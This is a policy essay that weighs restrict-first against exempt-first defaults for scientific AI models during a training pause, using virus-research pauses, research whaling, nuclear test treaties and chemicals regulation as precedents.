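In October 2025 Google and Yale University released Cell2Sentence-Scale, a hybrid with 27 billion parameters for studying individual cells. Its developers list the genes active in a cell, from most active to least, and the model reads the list as a sentence. According to the van Dijk Lab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card*, the developers further trained Gemma 2, one of Google's open language models, on data from more than 57 million human and mouse cells.

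Its best-known result concerns tumours that escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments for immune cells to recognise. In *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, Azizi and Perozzi (2025) explain that the team wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was already present. They simulated more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one based on patient samples with some interferon and the other on isolated cells with no immune surroundings. The model predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks an enzyme called CK2, would have a strong effect in the first setting and almost none in the second.

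The team then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one. Together they increased the display by roughly 50 per cent. Azizi and Perozzi say this effect of the drug had not been reported before. This is a real finding, though a result in laboratory cells is a long way from a treatment. Azizi and Perozzi don't say how many of the model's other predictions the team tested, so its success rate is unknown.

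It is also unclear whether the discovery required a hybrid. Azizi and Perozzi report that smaller versions of the model could not pick out the effect, which suggests that size mattered. The smaller versions also used language, so the comparison doesn't show whether language mattered.

The closest thing to an independent comparison is *scArchon* (Radig, Droit and colleagues, 2026), which used six data sets to test nine narrow tools that predict how cells respond to drugs or infection. On common statistical measures, almost half the tools did no better than a simple formula that adds the same average change to every cell. Radig and colleagues also tested Cell2Sentence, which did not beat the narrow tools. But they did not have enough computer memory to run its largest version, so they may have tested only the versions that Azizi and Perozzi had already found inadequate.

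The narrow tools could not easily have replaced it. They learn a treatment's effect from cells that have received that treatment, so screening 4,000 drugs would probably have required data on cells treated with each one.

Existing general models can do some of this work. In *Embeddings from language models are good learners for single-cell data analysis*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined descriptions written by language models with measurements from cells. This let them group cells and identify their types without training a new model, although they used further training for other tasks.

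A robotic laboratory might have found the drug without a model. Testing 4,000 drugs with and without interferon takes 8,000 small samples, or about 21 standard 384-well plates, before repeats and controls. The hybrid may mainly have saved the team some weeks of laboratory work, which is valuable, but much less so than finding a drug that would otherwise have been missed.

### Chemistry, proteins and borrowed tools

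The best 2026 evidence for chemistry is that the second SciReasoner scored 72 per cent on retrosynthesis, compared with 63 per cent for one specialist model and 70 per cent for a stronger one.

Suppose a chemist needs a five-step route and takes a model's first suggestion at each step. If the steps are independent, the whole route is right 19 per cent of the time with the hybrid SciReasoner, 17 per cent with the stronger specialist and 10 per cent with the weaker one. The hybrid nearly doubles the chemist's chances compared with the weaker specialist but barely improves them compared with the stronger one. Route-planning software usually tries many suggestions at each step, which would narrow the gap further.

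Tang and colleagues also tested the model on picking out active drug molecules from a large collection. The 5 per cent of molecules it ranked highest contained 7.70 times as many active ones as a random selection would, compared with 7.12 times for the best earlier method. If 100 of 10,000 molecules were active, a chemist who tested the top 500 would find about 38 active ones instead of 36.

Some of SciReasoner's advantage comes from information about three-dimensional shape, which a narrow model could also use. SciReasoner's scores fell when Tang and colleagues removed that information. But a narrow model would not write an explanation. In a blind comparison, experts rated SciReasoner's reasoning as good as or better than a leading language model's in 98 per cent of cases. Such explanations could help a chemist decide which suggestions to try, though a wrong answer can also come with a convincing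 explanation.

The case for hybrids is stronger for unfamiliar proteins. Tang and colleagues asked several systems to label proteins by what they do and where in the cell they work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the hybrid SciReasoner scored 0.59 and GPT-5.5, working without specialist tools, scored 0.31. Science would probably lose less than this gap suggests if regulators blocked the hybrid, because a general model could run BLAST, a program from 1990 that searches for similar sequences and scored 0.55.

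A search program like BLAST works less well when a protein has no close relatives to find. In predicting where in the cell such proteins work, BLAST scored 0.34, a narrow protein model scored 0.42 and SciReasoner scored 0.55. For these proteins, a restrict-first default could deprive biologists of better predictions than BLAST or the narrow model provides.

Results from protein folding support the opposite conclusion. Calpha scored 0.635 on domains from the CASP16 contest, while OpenDDE, a narrow program that also looks up related sequences, scored 0.872. A chat model that ran OpenDDE as a tool would therefore give a biologist much better structures than Calpha does, with no new training. Liu and colleagues, who built Calpha, object that a chat model's reasoning can affect such a program only through its fixed inputs. They hope a model will eventually be able to reconsider a structure after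 working out why it was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues think that progress towards automated discovery is limited by poor connections between models, tools and experiments, "not by a lack of powerful models". If they are right, scientists could achieve a lot during a pause by connecting what they already have. But Zhang and colleagues also want experimental results to feed back into every stage, including training the language model, and a pause might restrict that training.

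On this evidence, hybrid training has added nothing to the accuracy of protein folding, a little to chemistry and more to the study of unfamiliar proteins. These are differences in test scores, and nobody has measured how many medicines or materials would result from them. The estimate could also soon be out of date, because the oldest of these three hybrids is less than fourteen months old.

### What happened when America paused virus research

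There is better evidence about what a restrict-first default does to researchers. In October 2014 the US government stopped releasing new money for certain gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. (MERS is a respiratory disease that had killed many people in the Middle East.)

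The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). The government stopped work under contracts and asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception in writing if research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security".

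The pause affected a small field. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014) counted 18 affected grants and contracts at at least 14 institutions, while a single NIH institute issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013.

The first exceptions in that field came after only two months, when NIH exempted all five studies that used mice to model MERS, along with two influenza studies, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). By the end of the pause in December 2017, 10 of 21 projects had received money through exceptions, according to figures from NIH's director in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The review took 38 months, although officials had expected it to take 12.

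Many projects lost far more or far less time than the average. If the first seven exceptions are among the ten, those projects lost about 14 months between them. The remaining three of the ten lost between 6 and 114 months in total, and the 11 projects without exceptions lost up to 418. So between 77 and 95 per cent of the lost time fell on projects that never got an exception, and faster decisions on the successful applications would have saved little of it.

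The MERS studies closely parallel the case of a doubtful hybrid. Researchers wanted to make the virus sicken mice so they could test drugs and vaccines on them. That brought the work under a rule about mammals, although the changes were unlikely to make the virus worse for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of risky influenza experiments who had welcomed the pause, supported letting the coronavirus work resume. A rule that restricted every model with language output could similarly catch hybrids that posed little of the danger it was meant to prevent.

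Officials also stopped work that the pause was not supposed to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher, told a government committee that the stop order she received covered projects that included tracking viruses already in circulation, as GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports. The next month, the government issued guidance that such surveillance should continue unless it involved making the viruses more dangerous.

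Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison adapted to the gain-of-function research pause by studying mutations in a system without live virus, and planned to test them on viruses once the pause ended, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Paul Duprex of Boston University said colleagues' work was in limbo and much time was spent justifying it. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist with American funding, did not apply for an exception in 2014 and asked officials to define the forbidden experiments more clearly. Three years later, he still hoped to resubmit his proposals.

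The number of projects and the length of the pause are documented, but the value of the lost science is disputed. NIH's director thought gain-of-function studies were important for preparing against new viruses, while the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that artificially enhanced viruses had done almost nothing for preparedness. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by federal biosecurity advisers, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function work needed extra oversight and that some studies should not go ahead at all.

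A training pause would probably cause worse delays than the virus pause did. The virus pause withheld federal money, whereas a binding training pause would also stop privately funded work. NIH had about twenty projects to consider, while an authority responsible for hybrids might have hundreds. The 2014 criterion for exceptions was also based on urgency. A model for designing batteries could be perfectly safe without being urgent, so it would do badly under that criterion and better under one based on narrowness.

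### A stricter version since 2025

President Trump ordered new restrictions on "dangerous gain-of-function research" in May 2025. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, NIH told researchers it would end support for such projects if they were in countries of concern or lacked adequate oversight, and suspend the others.

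The dispute that followed was about how to treat doubtful cases. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH said it was inappropriate for staff to narrow the list because final decisions had to wait for a new oversight policy.

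This is a particularly strong restrict-first default, since officials could not release a project even when their own experts thought it harmless. When the new policy came out in late July 2026, a project suspended in June 2025 had been waiting for 13 months. In 2014, a third of the affected projects had exceptions after two months. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days and kept the listed projects paused until NIH had set its requirements.

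The comparison suggests that scientists lose far more when a restriction begins before anyone has written a procedure for getting out of it. The developer of a hybrid model could face this problem in a training pause if the ban took effect immediately and the exemption rules came later.

### Giving up, and paying to apply

The virus pause provides little evidence about projects that researchers abandoned for good. Shea suggested in 2014 that people might leave the field or that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions, but these were predictions. A long wait could outlast a project's funding, since many research grants run only four or five years.

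Restricting first would probably favour rich institutions as well. No figures from the virus pause show this, but the compute needed to train a hybrid gives some idea of the problem. The abstract on the Cell2Sentence model card mentions over a billion tokens of training data, which would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That seems too low for 57 million cells, since it comes to only about 18 tokens each. If the model read every cell once, with 1,000 gene names per cell and three tokens per name, training took closer to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

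An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would need about 110 hours for the lower figure and 19,000 for the higher one. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the training would cost between about $330 and $58,000, leaving out salaries and failed attempts. Paying a specialist for a few months to prepare an application could therefore cost more than the training. A large company could easily afford this and could reuse the same staff for its next application, but a university group might make do with an older model.

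### What science could lose from exemptions

Exempting hybrids by default would avoid most of these losses at first. Science could still lose if general projects presented as scientific drew money and people away from real scientific projects. Nobody can measure this effect yet, because there has never been a binding training pause to create an incentive to present general projects that way.

Scientific projects and developers who abused the exemption might not compete mainly for computing power. A single 10²⁵ FLOP run would use as much compute as about 360 runs the size of Cell2Sentence-Scale, using the higher estimate of that model's training compute. But a pause on ordinary training could leave many chips idle, so the price of compute might fall even if some developers abused the exemption. People who understand both biology and machine learning would still be scarce, and so would laboratory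 time. The silmitasertib prediction became useful only after someone tested it on cells, and training more models would not have added laboratory capacity for such tests.

A larger danger for honest scientists is that one scandal could end the exemption for everybody. Suppose that 50 projects use the exemption, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a scandal that leads governments to withdraw it. The exemption then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 22 per cent chance of lasting three. If the chance per project is only 0.1 per cent, the exemption has an 86 per cent chance of lasting three years. These probabilities are invented, but they show that whether a developer keeps its exemption could depend more on other developers' conduct than on its own.

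Virology provides some support for the worry. The laboratory accidents that prompted the 2014 pause involved anthrax and influenza samples at government facilities, and the NSABB Working Group noted that they did not involve gain-of-function studies. Researchers elsewhere still lost their funding. In 2023 The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research* reported that questions about whether Covid had leaked from a Chinese laboratory were reducing funding for American scientists who collected or altered dangerous pathogens, although no leak had been proven.

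A restrict-first authority could also face a scandal if it approved a project that turned out to be training a general model. But it would have records of its checks on the other projects, which might help it keep them running. An exempt-first authority might know very little about the honest projects when the scandal broke, and would have to examine them all at once or stop them all.

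## How would each default change what developers build and declare?

The calculations so far use a fixed share of dangerously general hybrid models, one in ten, but in practice developers would respond to the rule. If a pause forbids general training but permits scientific training, a company that wants a general model has a reason to call it a scientific one. This relabelling is the main worry about exempting hybrids by default. A restrict-first default would also change behaviour, by giving developers a reason to leave useful features out of their models or to put their effort into winning permission.

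### How an exemption changes who applies

Suppose that without a pause, laboratories would propose 100 scientific hybrids a year, 10 of them dangerously general. A pause then blocks 60 other dangerous projects, and half of their developers apply for the exemption by citing the science in their plans. The regulator now has 130 applications, 40 of them dangerous, so the dangerous share rises from 10 to 31 per cent.

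If a wrongful exemption is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the appropriate threshold is 20 per cent. At that threshold, a regulator that knew only the average would have permitted all of the original 100, but it should now refuse all 130, including the 90 safe ones.

Testing each model helps, but the newcomers still make it harder for honest applicants to pass. Before the newcomers arrived, the regulator would have refused a model only if its test score was at least 2.25 times as typical of dangerous models as of safe ones. Now safe applicants outnumber dangerous ones by only 90 to 40, so the cut-off falls to (90/40) × (1/4) ≈ 0.56. To avoid refusal, the enzyme laboratory now needs a score about 1.8 times as typical of safe models as of dangerous ones, although nothing about its project has changed.

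Some newcomers would be doing real science. A company with idle chips and staff might begin serious protein research, which is roughly what the Institute for Progress hopes a slowdown would encourage. If 60 such projects also applied, and one in ten was dangerous, the dangerous share would be 46 out of 190, or 24 per cent. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the ratio of would-be general developers to real scientists among the applicants.

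### A run that is one-fifth science

Relabelling doesn't require a lie. Suppose that a pause caps general training at 10²⁴ FLOP and exempts scientific training, and that a company plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. One-fifth of the training data are scientific, and the company accurately describes the model as one for science. The scientific data account for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rest of the run takes

10²⁵ × (1 − 1/5) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

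which exceeds the cap eightfold. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a strong general model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The non-scientific part of this "scientific" run would be enough to train it twice.

Requiring that most of the data be scientific wouldn't solve the problem. If 51 per cent were scientific, the general part would still take 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would stay within the cap only if the scientific share were at least 1 − (cap / size of the run), which is 90 per cent for this run and 99 per cent for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Any fixed percentage therefore permits more general training as runs get larger.

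The sum is inexact because it leaves out any general ability a model gains from scientific data. Training on physics papers and analysis code probably improves reasoning and programming too. The regulator would also have to decide whether a chemistry textbook counts as science or as ordinary English.

The company might also have good reasons to include general data, since *Intern-S1-Pro* argues that general training may improve the science. New captions for scientific images made up only about 4.5 per cent of that model's 6 trillion training tokens, though some of the rest was presumably scientific too. By contrast, ordinary text made up perhaps 19 per cent of SciReasoner's further pretraining, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A regulator would therefore learn little from the mere presence of general data in an application. The amount is more informative, since SciReasoner's general training used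 about one five-hundredth of the cap and the company's would use eight times the cap.

### Whaling for research

Whaling is the best-documented case of a research exemption inside an international ban. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and under whatever conditions it thinks fit. The convention also lets permit holders sell the meat. In 1982 the members agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season.

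Japanese whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the 18 years of that programme, an average of about 370 a year, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). In 2005 Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the final scientific review of the first. The new programme roughly doubled the annual target to 850 minke whales, added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and had no end date.

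Australia took Japan to the Court in 2010, arguing that this was a large commercial venture "masked" as research (IISD, 2014). In March 2014, the Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the permits.

The judges did not try to define scientific research, and they did not ask what Japanese officials really wanted. Their test had two parts. They asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. JARPA II passed the first part, since the judges accepted that its activities could broadly count as research. It failed the second for several reasons:

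- Its aims overlapped heavily with those of the first programme, so they did not explain why it needed so many more whales.
- The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living ones.
- Whalers caught 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks at all, yet Japan changed neither its aims nor its targets.
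- After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither was about the programme's aims.

A pause could adopt this test for hybrids. The company with the mixed run would have to explain why its scientific aim needed 10²⁵ FLOP, and why four-fifths of that had to go to general training. Good evidence might be a set of smaller trials in which scientific performance fell as the amount of general data was reduced. In Calpha's trial, using less general data reduced general ability without improving folding. That is a reasonable argument for keeping some general data, but it would not justify using thousands of times as much.

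The test also works when a company has mixed motives, as most would. The International Court of Justice allowed Japan to sell whale meat to pay for research but not to kill extra whales for the money, because the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". Likewise, a company could hope to make money from a hybrid as long as the science alone justified the size of the training run.

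But as enforcement of a ban, the judgment came very late. Japan had been hunting under research permits for about 27 years, and the case took nearly four. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that the decision did not stop Japan's hunt in the North Pacific and allowed future research whaling that met the convention's requirements. Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 with a new programme and a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

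Part of the problem was that Japan issued permits to its own whalers, while the commission's scientific committee could only review the plans and comment. An AI exemption that let each government certify its own laboratories would have the same weakness. The carve-outs in Scher and colleagues' draft would avoid it because the United States and China could each veto them.

In other ways whaling makes a research exemption look safer than it would be for AI. The harm from whaling grows with the number of whales killed, so the moratorium could still work despite a few hundred deaths a year, but the harm from wrongly exempting AI models could come mostly from a single model. Revoking a whaling permit protects every whale still alive, whereas revoking a training permit after training leaves a finished model that people may already have copied. An outsider can also see how much meat and how much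 data a whaling programme yields, because they are separate products. This is harder with a hybrid model that designs enzymes and writes software, because it uses the same parameters for both.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 such explosions and the Soviet Union about 120. Under Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons were to share in any benefits. But the treaty barred them from building the devices, even for digging, because a device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city. Countries that already had the bomb were to carry out the explosions for them.

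In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed a group to tighten their controls on nuclear sales. India tested weapons openly in 1998. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it needed no exemption for the 1974 test, though the test is often cited as an abuse of the treaty's peaceful exemption. The test is better evidence that a scientific or civilian label can soften other countries' reaction to something they would otherwise condemn, and that they may not be able to reverse it afterwards.

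In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons larger than 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they applied the same limit to each peaceful nuclear explosion. Neither side would then have gained anything by calling a large weapons test peaceful. A training pause could limit relabelling in a similar way, by excusing scientific projects from delays or fees while holding them to the same cap on general training as other projects.

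The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further and banned every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. China pressed for an exemption for peaceful explosions until late in the negotiations. It settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the exemption, but only by consensus and only if nobody would gain a military benefit. The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

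This history only partly supports restricting hybrids. An inspector can easily tell AlphaFold 3 from a chat model, whereas no inspector could have told a peaceful nuclear device from a military one by its design. The comparison fits much better when a hybrid starts from a chat model and keeps most of its abilities. The countries that accepted the ban also gave up little. By 1996 few people still expected nuclear excavation to be worth the fallout, and the United States had abandoned it in the 1970s. Scientific AI already produces useful results, so a complete ban would sacrifice much more.

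### Do science programmes already train general models?

Ordinary scientific programmes already include a lot of general training. Developers aren't doing this to avoid a rule, because calling their work science doesn't yet gain them an exemption.

The largest is probably the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). President Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), instructs the Department of Energy to build a platform with the computing power for large-scale training, "domain-specific foundation models", and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order also places the programme within a race for dominance in AI and promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". A lawyer for any participating laboratory could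 therefore honestly describe its work as either science or AI development, citing the same order.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve awards worth $159 million, which bring the first year's total to 297 projects. Despite the title, most of the listed projects look narrow. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and tools for designing enzymes. The department calls the University of Washington's enzyme software "foundational SI tools", apparently using SI as its general word for AI. That label is useful for winning funds from an administration that likes the term, but it would be a serious liability under a treaty that bans superintelligence. If a pause began, the project's leaders would sensibly change the wording but not the software.

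Genesis-Science-1 would be much harder to classify. The Department of Energy announced this open model in August 2026 as the first of a family. Its call for contributors says researchers can adapt the family to "a wide range of scientific domains and use cases" (Department of Energy, 2026). The department's partner Arcee, an American company that makes open models, has found the computing power and will train the model. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes it as a model and research system for completing scientific computing workflows, with a record that others can reproduce.

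A Chinese press report, DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), has the most detail on the training. The data will include scientific text, code, technical documents and specialised data sets. Training will also use simulated research settings, where the model must modernise old Fortran programs, use a command line, run simulations, recover from errors and revise its plan. Scientists will approve important decisions. The developers have not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot tell whether its training would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

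National laboratories have good reason to want all of this, because much of their work is keeping old code working when runs fail. But a model that can repair unfamiliar software and carry out a long task with little help is also useful far outside science. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, a rule based on purpose would exempt Genesis-Science-1, while a rule based on ability probably wouldn't.

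The same department is paying Argonne National Laboratory $30 million to lead a consortium that will build "self-improving AI models" for several scientific fields, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The phrase may only mean models that learn from each new experiment, but it could still alarm a pause regulator, because many supporters of a pause fear self-improvement most.

The AI companies' own science work depends even more directly on general models. OpenAI for Science pairs the company's most advanced models with research tools, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*. If OpenAI's scientists wanted a better chemistry assistant, the obvious step would be to train a better general model. Reflection AI, which will supply models to the national laboratories, wants to be the leading American developer of the most advanced open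 models (Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026)). Under an exempt-first default, companies like these would have to relabel almost nothing, because they could describe their plans accurately and still have a fair claim to be training for science.

Interest in the Genesis programme gives some idea of how many developers might apply for an exemption. DeepTech reports about 5,000 applications for the first 278 Genesis projects. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven technology companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. The project applicants wanted funding and access, and most of them probably had real scientific projects. Permission to train during a pause could be worth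 far more to an AI company than one of these grants, so an exemption might well attract at least as much interest.

### What restricting first would encourage

Under a restrict-first default, developers can avoid restriction by leaving out whatever triggers it, so if language is the trigger, they would build models without it. On present evidence, this would not reduce accuracy in protein folding, but it might worsen predictions about proteins without close relatives. Cell2Sentence-Scale is built on a language model, so its developers would have to start again without one.

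Supporters of a pause might welcome some of this, since narrower models are easier to classify and developers otherwise have little reason to build them. But it would hurt projects where training on language and data together improves the science.

A restrict-first default also makes exceptions valuable, so industries would lobby for them. Scher and colleagues' draft mentions exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and battery makers would have an obvious reason to ask for one too. Each industry would gain a lot from its own exception, while the added risk would be spread over everyone, so the lobbying would probably be one-sided. Developers would again relabel borderline models, this time to fit an exception. A company that designs enzymes for detergents might claim that some of them have medical uses, but at least someone would examine that claim before training started.

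If the pause applied in only some countries, developers could also move. Norway and Iceland kept whaling legally because they had objected to the moratorium and so were not bound by it. The SciReasoner models and Intern-S1-Pro all came from researchers in Shanghai, so a strict rule in the United States alone would not have prevented any of them. American chemists might have used the Chinese models. This argument is weaker against a treaty that includes China, and it applies to the whole pause as much as to the default for hybrids.

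Large companies would probably do well under either default. If restricting first made it too expensive for universities to apply with their own projects, they might join a company's approved project instead. Genesis has already moved some way in this direction without a pause. Its large teams had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered every other group, including universities and national laboratories, in the first awards. Companies that already supply a government's science programme would also find it easier to explain to officials why a carve-out should cover them, whatever their reasons for joining. Exempting first helps large companies because few others can afford a run big enough for relabelling to matter.

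The defaults would also affect what developers choose to find out about their models. Under an exempt-first rule, testing a hybrid for general abilities can only hurt the laboratory's position, so it might not run the tests. A restrict-first rule would make the laboratory produce evidence, though it would prefer tests that make its model look narrowest.

### Could penalties keep the labels honest?

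People who would exempt first can reply that relabelling is a kind of fraud, and that regulators control fraud in other fields without banning the honest activity. Let *G* be what a forbidden model is worth to a company, *F* the penalty for relabelling and *d* the chance that inspectors catch it. If they also delete the model, relabelling pays only when (1 − *d*)*G* > *dF*, so it stops paying once

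*d* > *G* / (*G* + *F*)

If a company that is caught loses a model worth $1 billion and pays a $4 billion penalty, inspectors need to catch just over one case in five to deter it. With a penalty of $100 million, they need to catch 91 per cent. If the company can keep the model after paying $100 million, even certain detection won't deter it.

A large relabelled run would be hard to hide from the people working on it. Scher and colleagues' verification plan includes interviews and whistleblowers, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the means to slow AI down. Some of them would presumably object if their employer called an ordinary chat model a chemistry project. Inspectors could also look at what exempt projects produce, as the International Court of Justice did when it counted Japan's papers. They would have reason to question a company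 that trained three "materials models" but never published or sold anything related to materials.

Reputation deters companies less evenly. A drug company that expects to train a hybrid every year would lose a lot if regulators barred it from the exemption. A company that wants one very capable general model might accept the same ban, since it would already have the model. After testing a nuclear device in 1974, India likewise lost Canada's cooperation but kept what it had learnt.

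The reply works best against false statements, but the hardest cases may not contain any. The company with the mixed run truthfully told the regulator that one-fifth of its data were scientific. But judges can disagree about whether its plan was reasonable for its scientific aims. In the whaling case, four of the sixteen judges voted against the finding that Japan's permits fell outside the research exemption. A company in a similar position could sincerely expect to win, and a heavy fine would then do little to deter it. The same fine might deter the enzyme laboratory, which has less confidence in its lawyers.

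## Who would have to prove what, and could they?

The "burden of proof" covers several separate questions. One is who has to produce the evidence, which means running tests, paying for them and handing over the results. Another is who loses if the evidence is indecisive. The rules also have to settle what happens if the enzyme laboratory applies and the authority never answers.

In their simplest forms, the two defaults work like this:

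| | Restrict-first | Exempt-first |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | The laboratory | The regulator |
| Who loses if it is indecisive? | The laboratory, which may not train | The regulator, which may not stop the training |
| What if the authority stays silent? | The laboratory waits | The laboratory goes ahead |

Drafters can mix these answers. An exempt-first law could make the laboratory test its model and hand over the results, but allow the training if the results were unclear. A restrict-first law could treat silence as approval after a deadline, as the treaty on MIRI's book website does.

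Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an application counts as refused if the technical body doesn't respond. The draft is vaguer about evidence. It doesn't require any test results, but the technical body may ask for any further documents, which could include tests of the starting model or results from a small trial. A laboratory preparing an application would have to guess what would be enough.

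In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, which advised California on its AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer could certify its own exemption or need a third party or regulator to do so, and that the exemption could be temporary or permanent. They also sketch a rule that would exempt open-source models by default. The state could restrict such models only by showing that they materially increase a specific risk, that milder measures aren't enough, and that the restriction is narrowly tailored. If a pause applied this rule to hybrids, the regulator would probably lose a case against Calpha, because anyone can already download the stronger general model it came from.

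### Fifty years of chemicals law

Regulators of industrial chemicals have tried several of these combinations on thousands of substances, so there are real figures on what each one produces.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 mostly exempted chemicals by default. About 62,000 were already on the market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews, and they stayed there unless the agency could justify acting. To make a company test one of them, EPA had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure might be substantial. EPA often would have needed the results of a test to make a good case for requiring it.

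Stephenson (2009), an official at the federal government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *Chemical Regulation* that a rule requiring tests took between 2 and 10 years to finish and could cost EPA hundreds of thousands of dollars. In three decades, the agency had required tests for only about 200 chemicals, or roughly six a year. At that rate, requiring tests for all 80,000 chemicals then in use would have taken some 13,000 years.

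EPA had restricted just five existing chemicals by then. It spent ten years on a rule to phase out nearly all asbestos products, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of it for lack of "substantial evidence". EPA completed no further bans or limits under that part of the act in the next 18 years. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, so a regulator can evidently lose under a demanding standard even when the danger is well established. The danger from a hybrid that has not yet been trained would be much less well established.

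New chemicals got a little more scrutiny. Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making one, and could normally start if the agency did nothing. They had to submit any safety data they already had, but didn't have to produce any. Stephenson reports that 85 per cent of the notices contained no health or safety test data. Some of these tests take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them. This is fairly good evidence that developers would avoid testing their hybrids if they were exempt by default.

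### What happened when the burden moved

In 2016, Congress ended the rule that let companies manufacture a new chemical if EPA didn't object. EPA now has to rule on the risk of every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, and if it lacks the information to decide, it must restrict the chemical in the meantime. According to a report described in the National Law Review, the agency's workload increased about fivefold.

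The deadline stayed at 90 days. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), EPA typically met it for less than 10 per cent of the reviews it completed between 2017 and 2022. GAO also interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 said they had experienced delays. Six said the process gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones, and four said it harmed innovation. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check all the companies' claims. Still, the complaint about older products would apply to a pause, because a slow authority would favour models that were already available.

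The queue was still long this year. The *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) from the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports 571 submissions waiting on 1 June, down from 584 in January. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counts more than 444 new chemicals in the queue, with about 92 per cent past the deadline and over 300 waiting more than a year.

The American restrict-first rule has mostly led to conditional permission after a long wait, with few outright refusals. In the first half of 2026, EPA found only 13 new chemicals, microorganisms or uses unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond. In every other review it completed, EPA found that there might be such a risk. That finding leads to an order, which usually allows production under conditions such as limits on workers' exposure. A pause authority might also come to grant conditional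 permission, if it can find conditions that make a doubtful hybrid safe.

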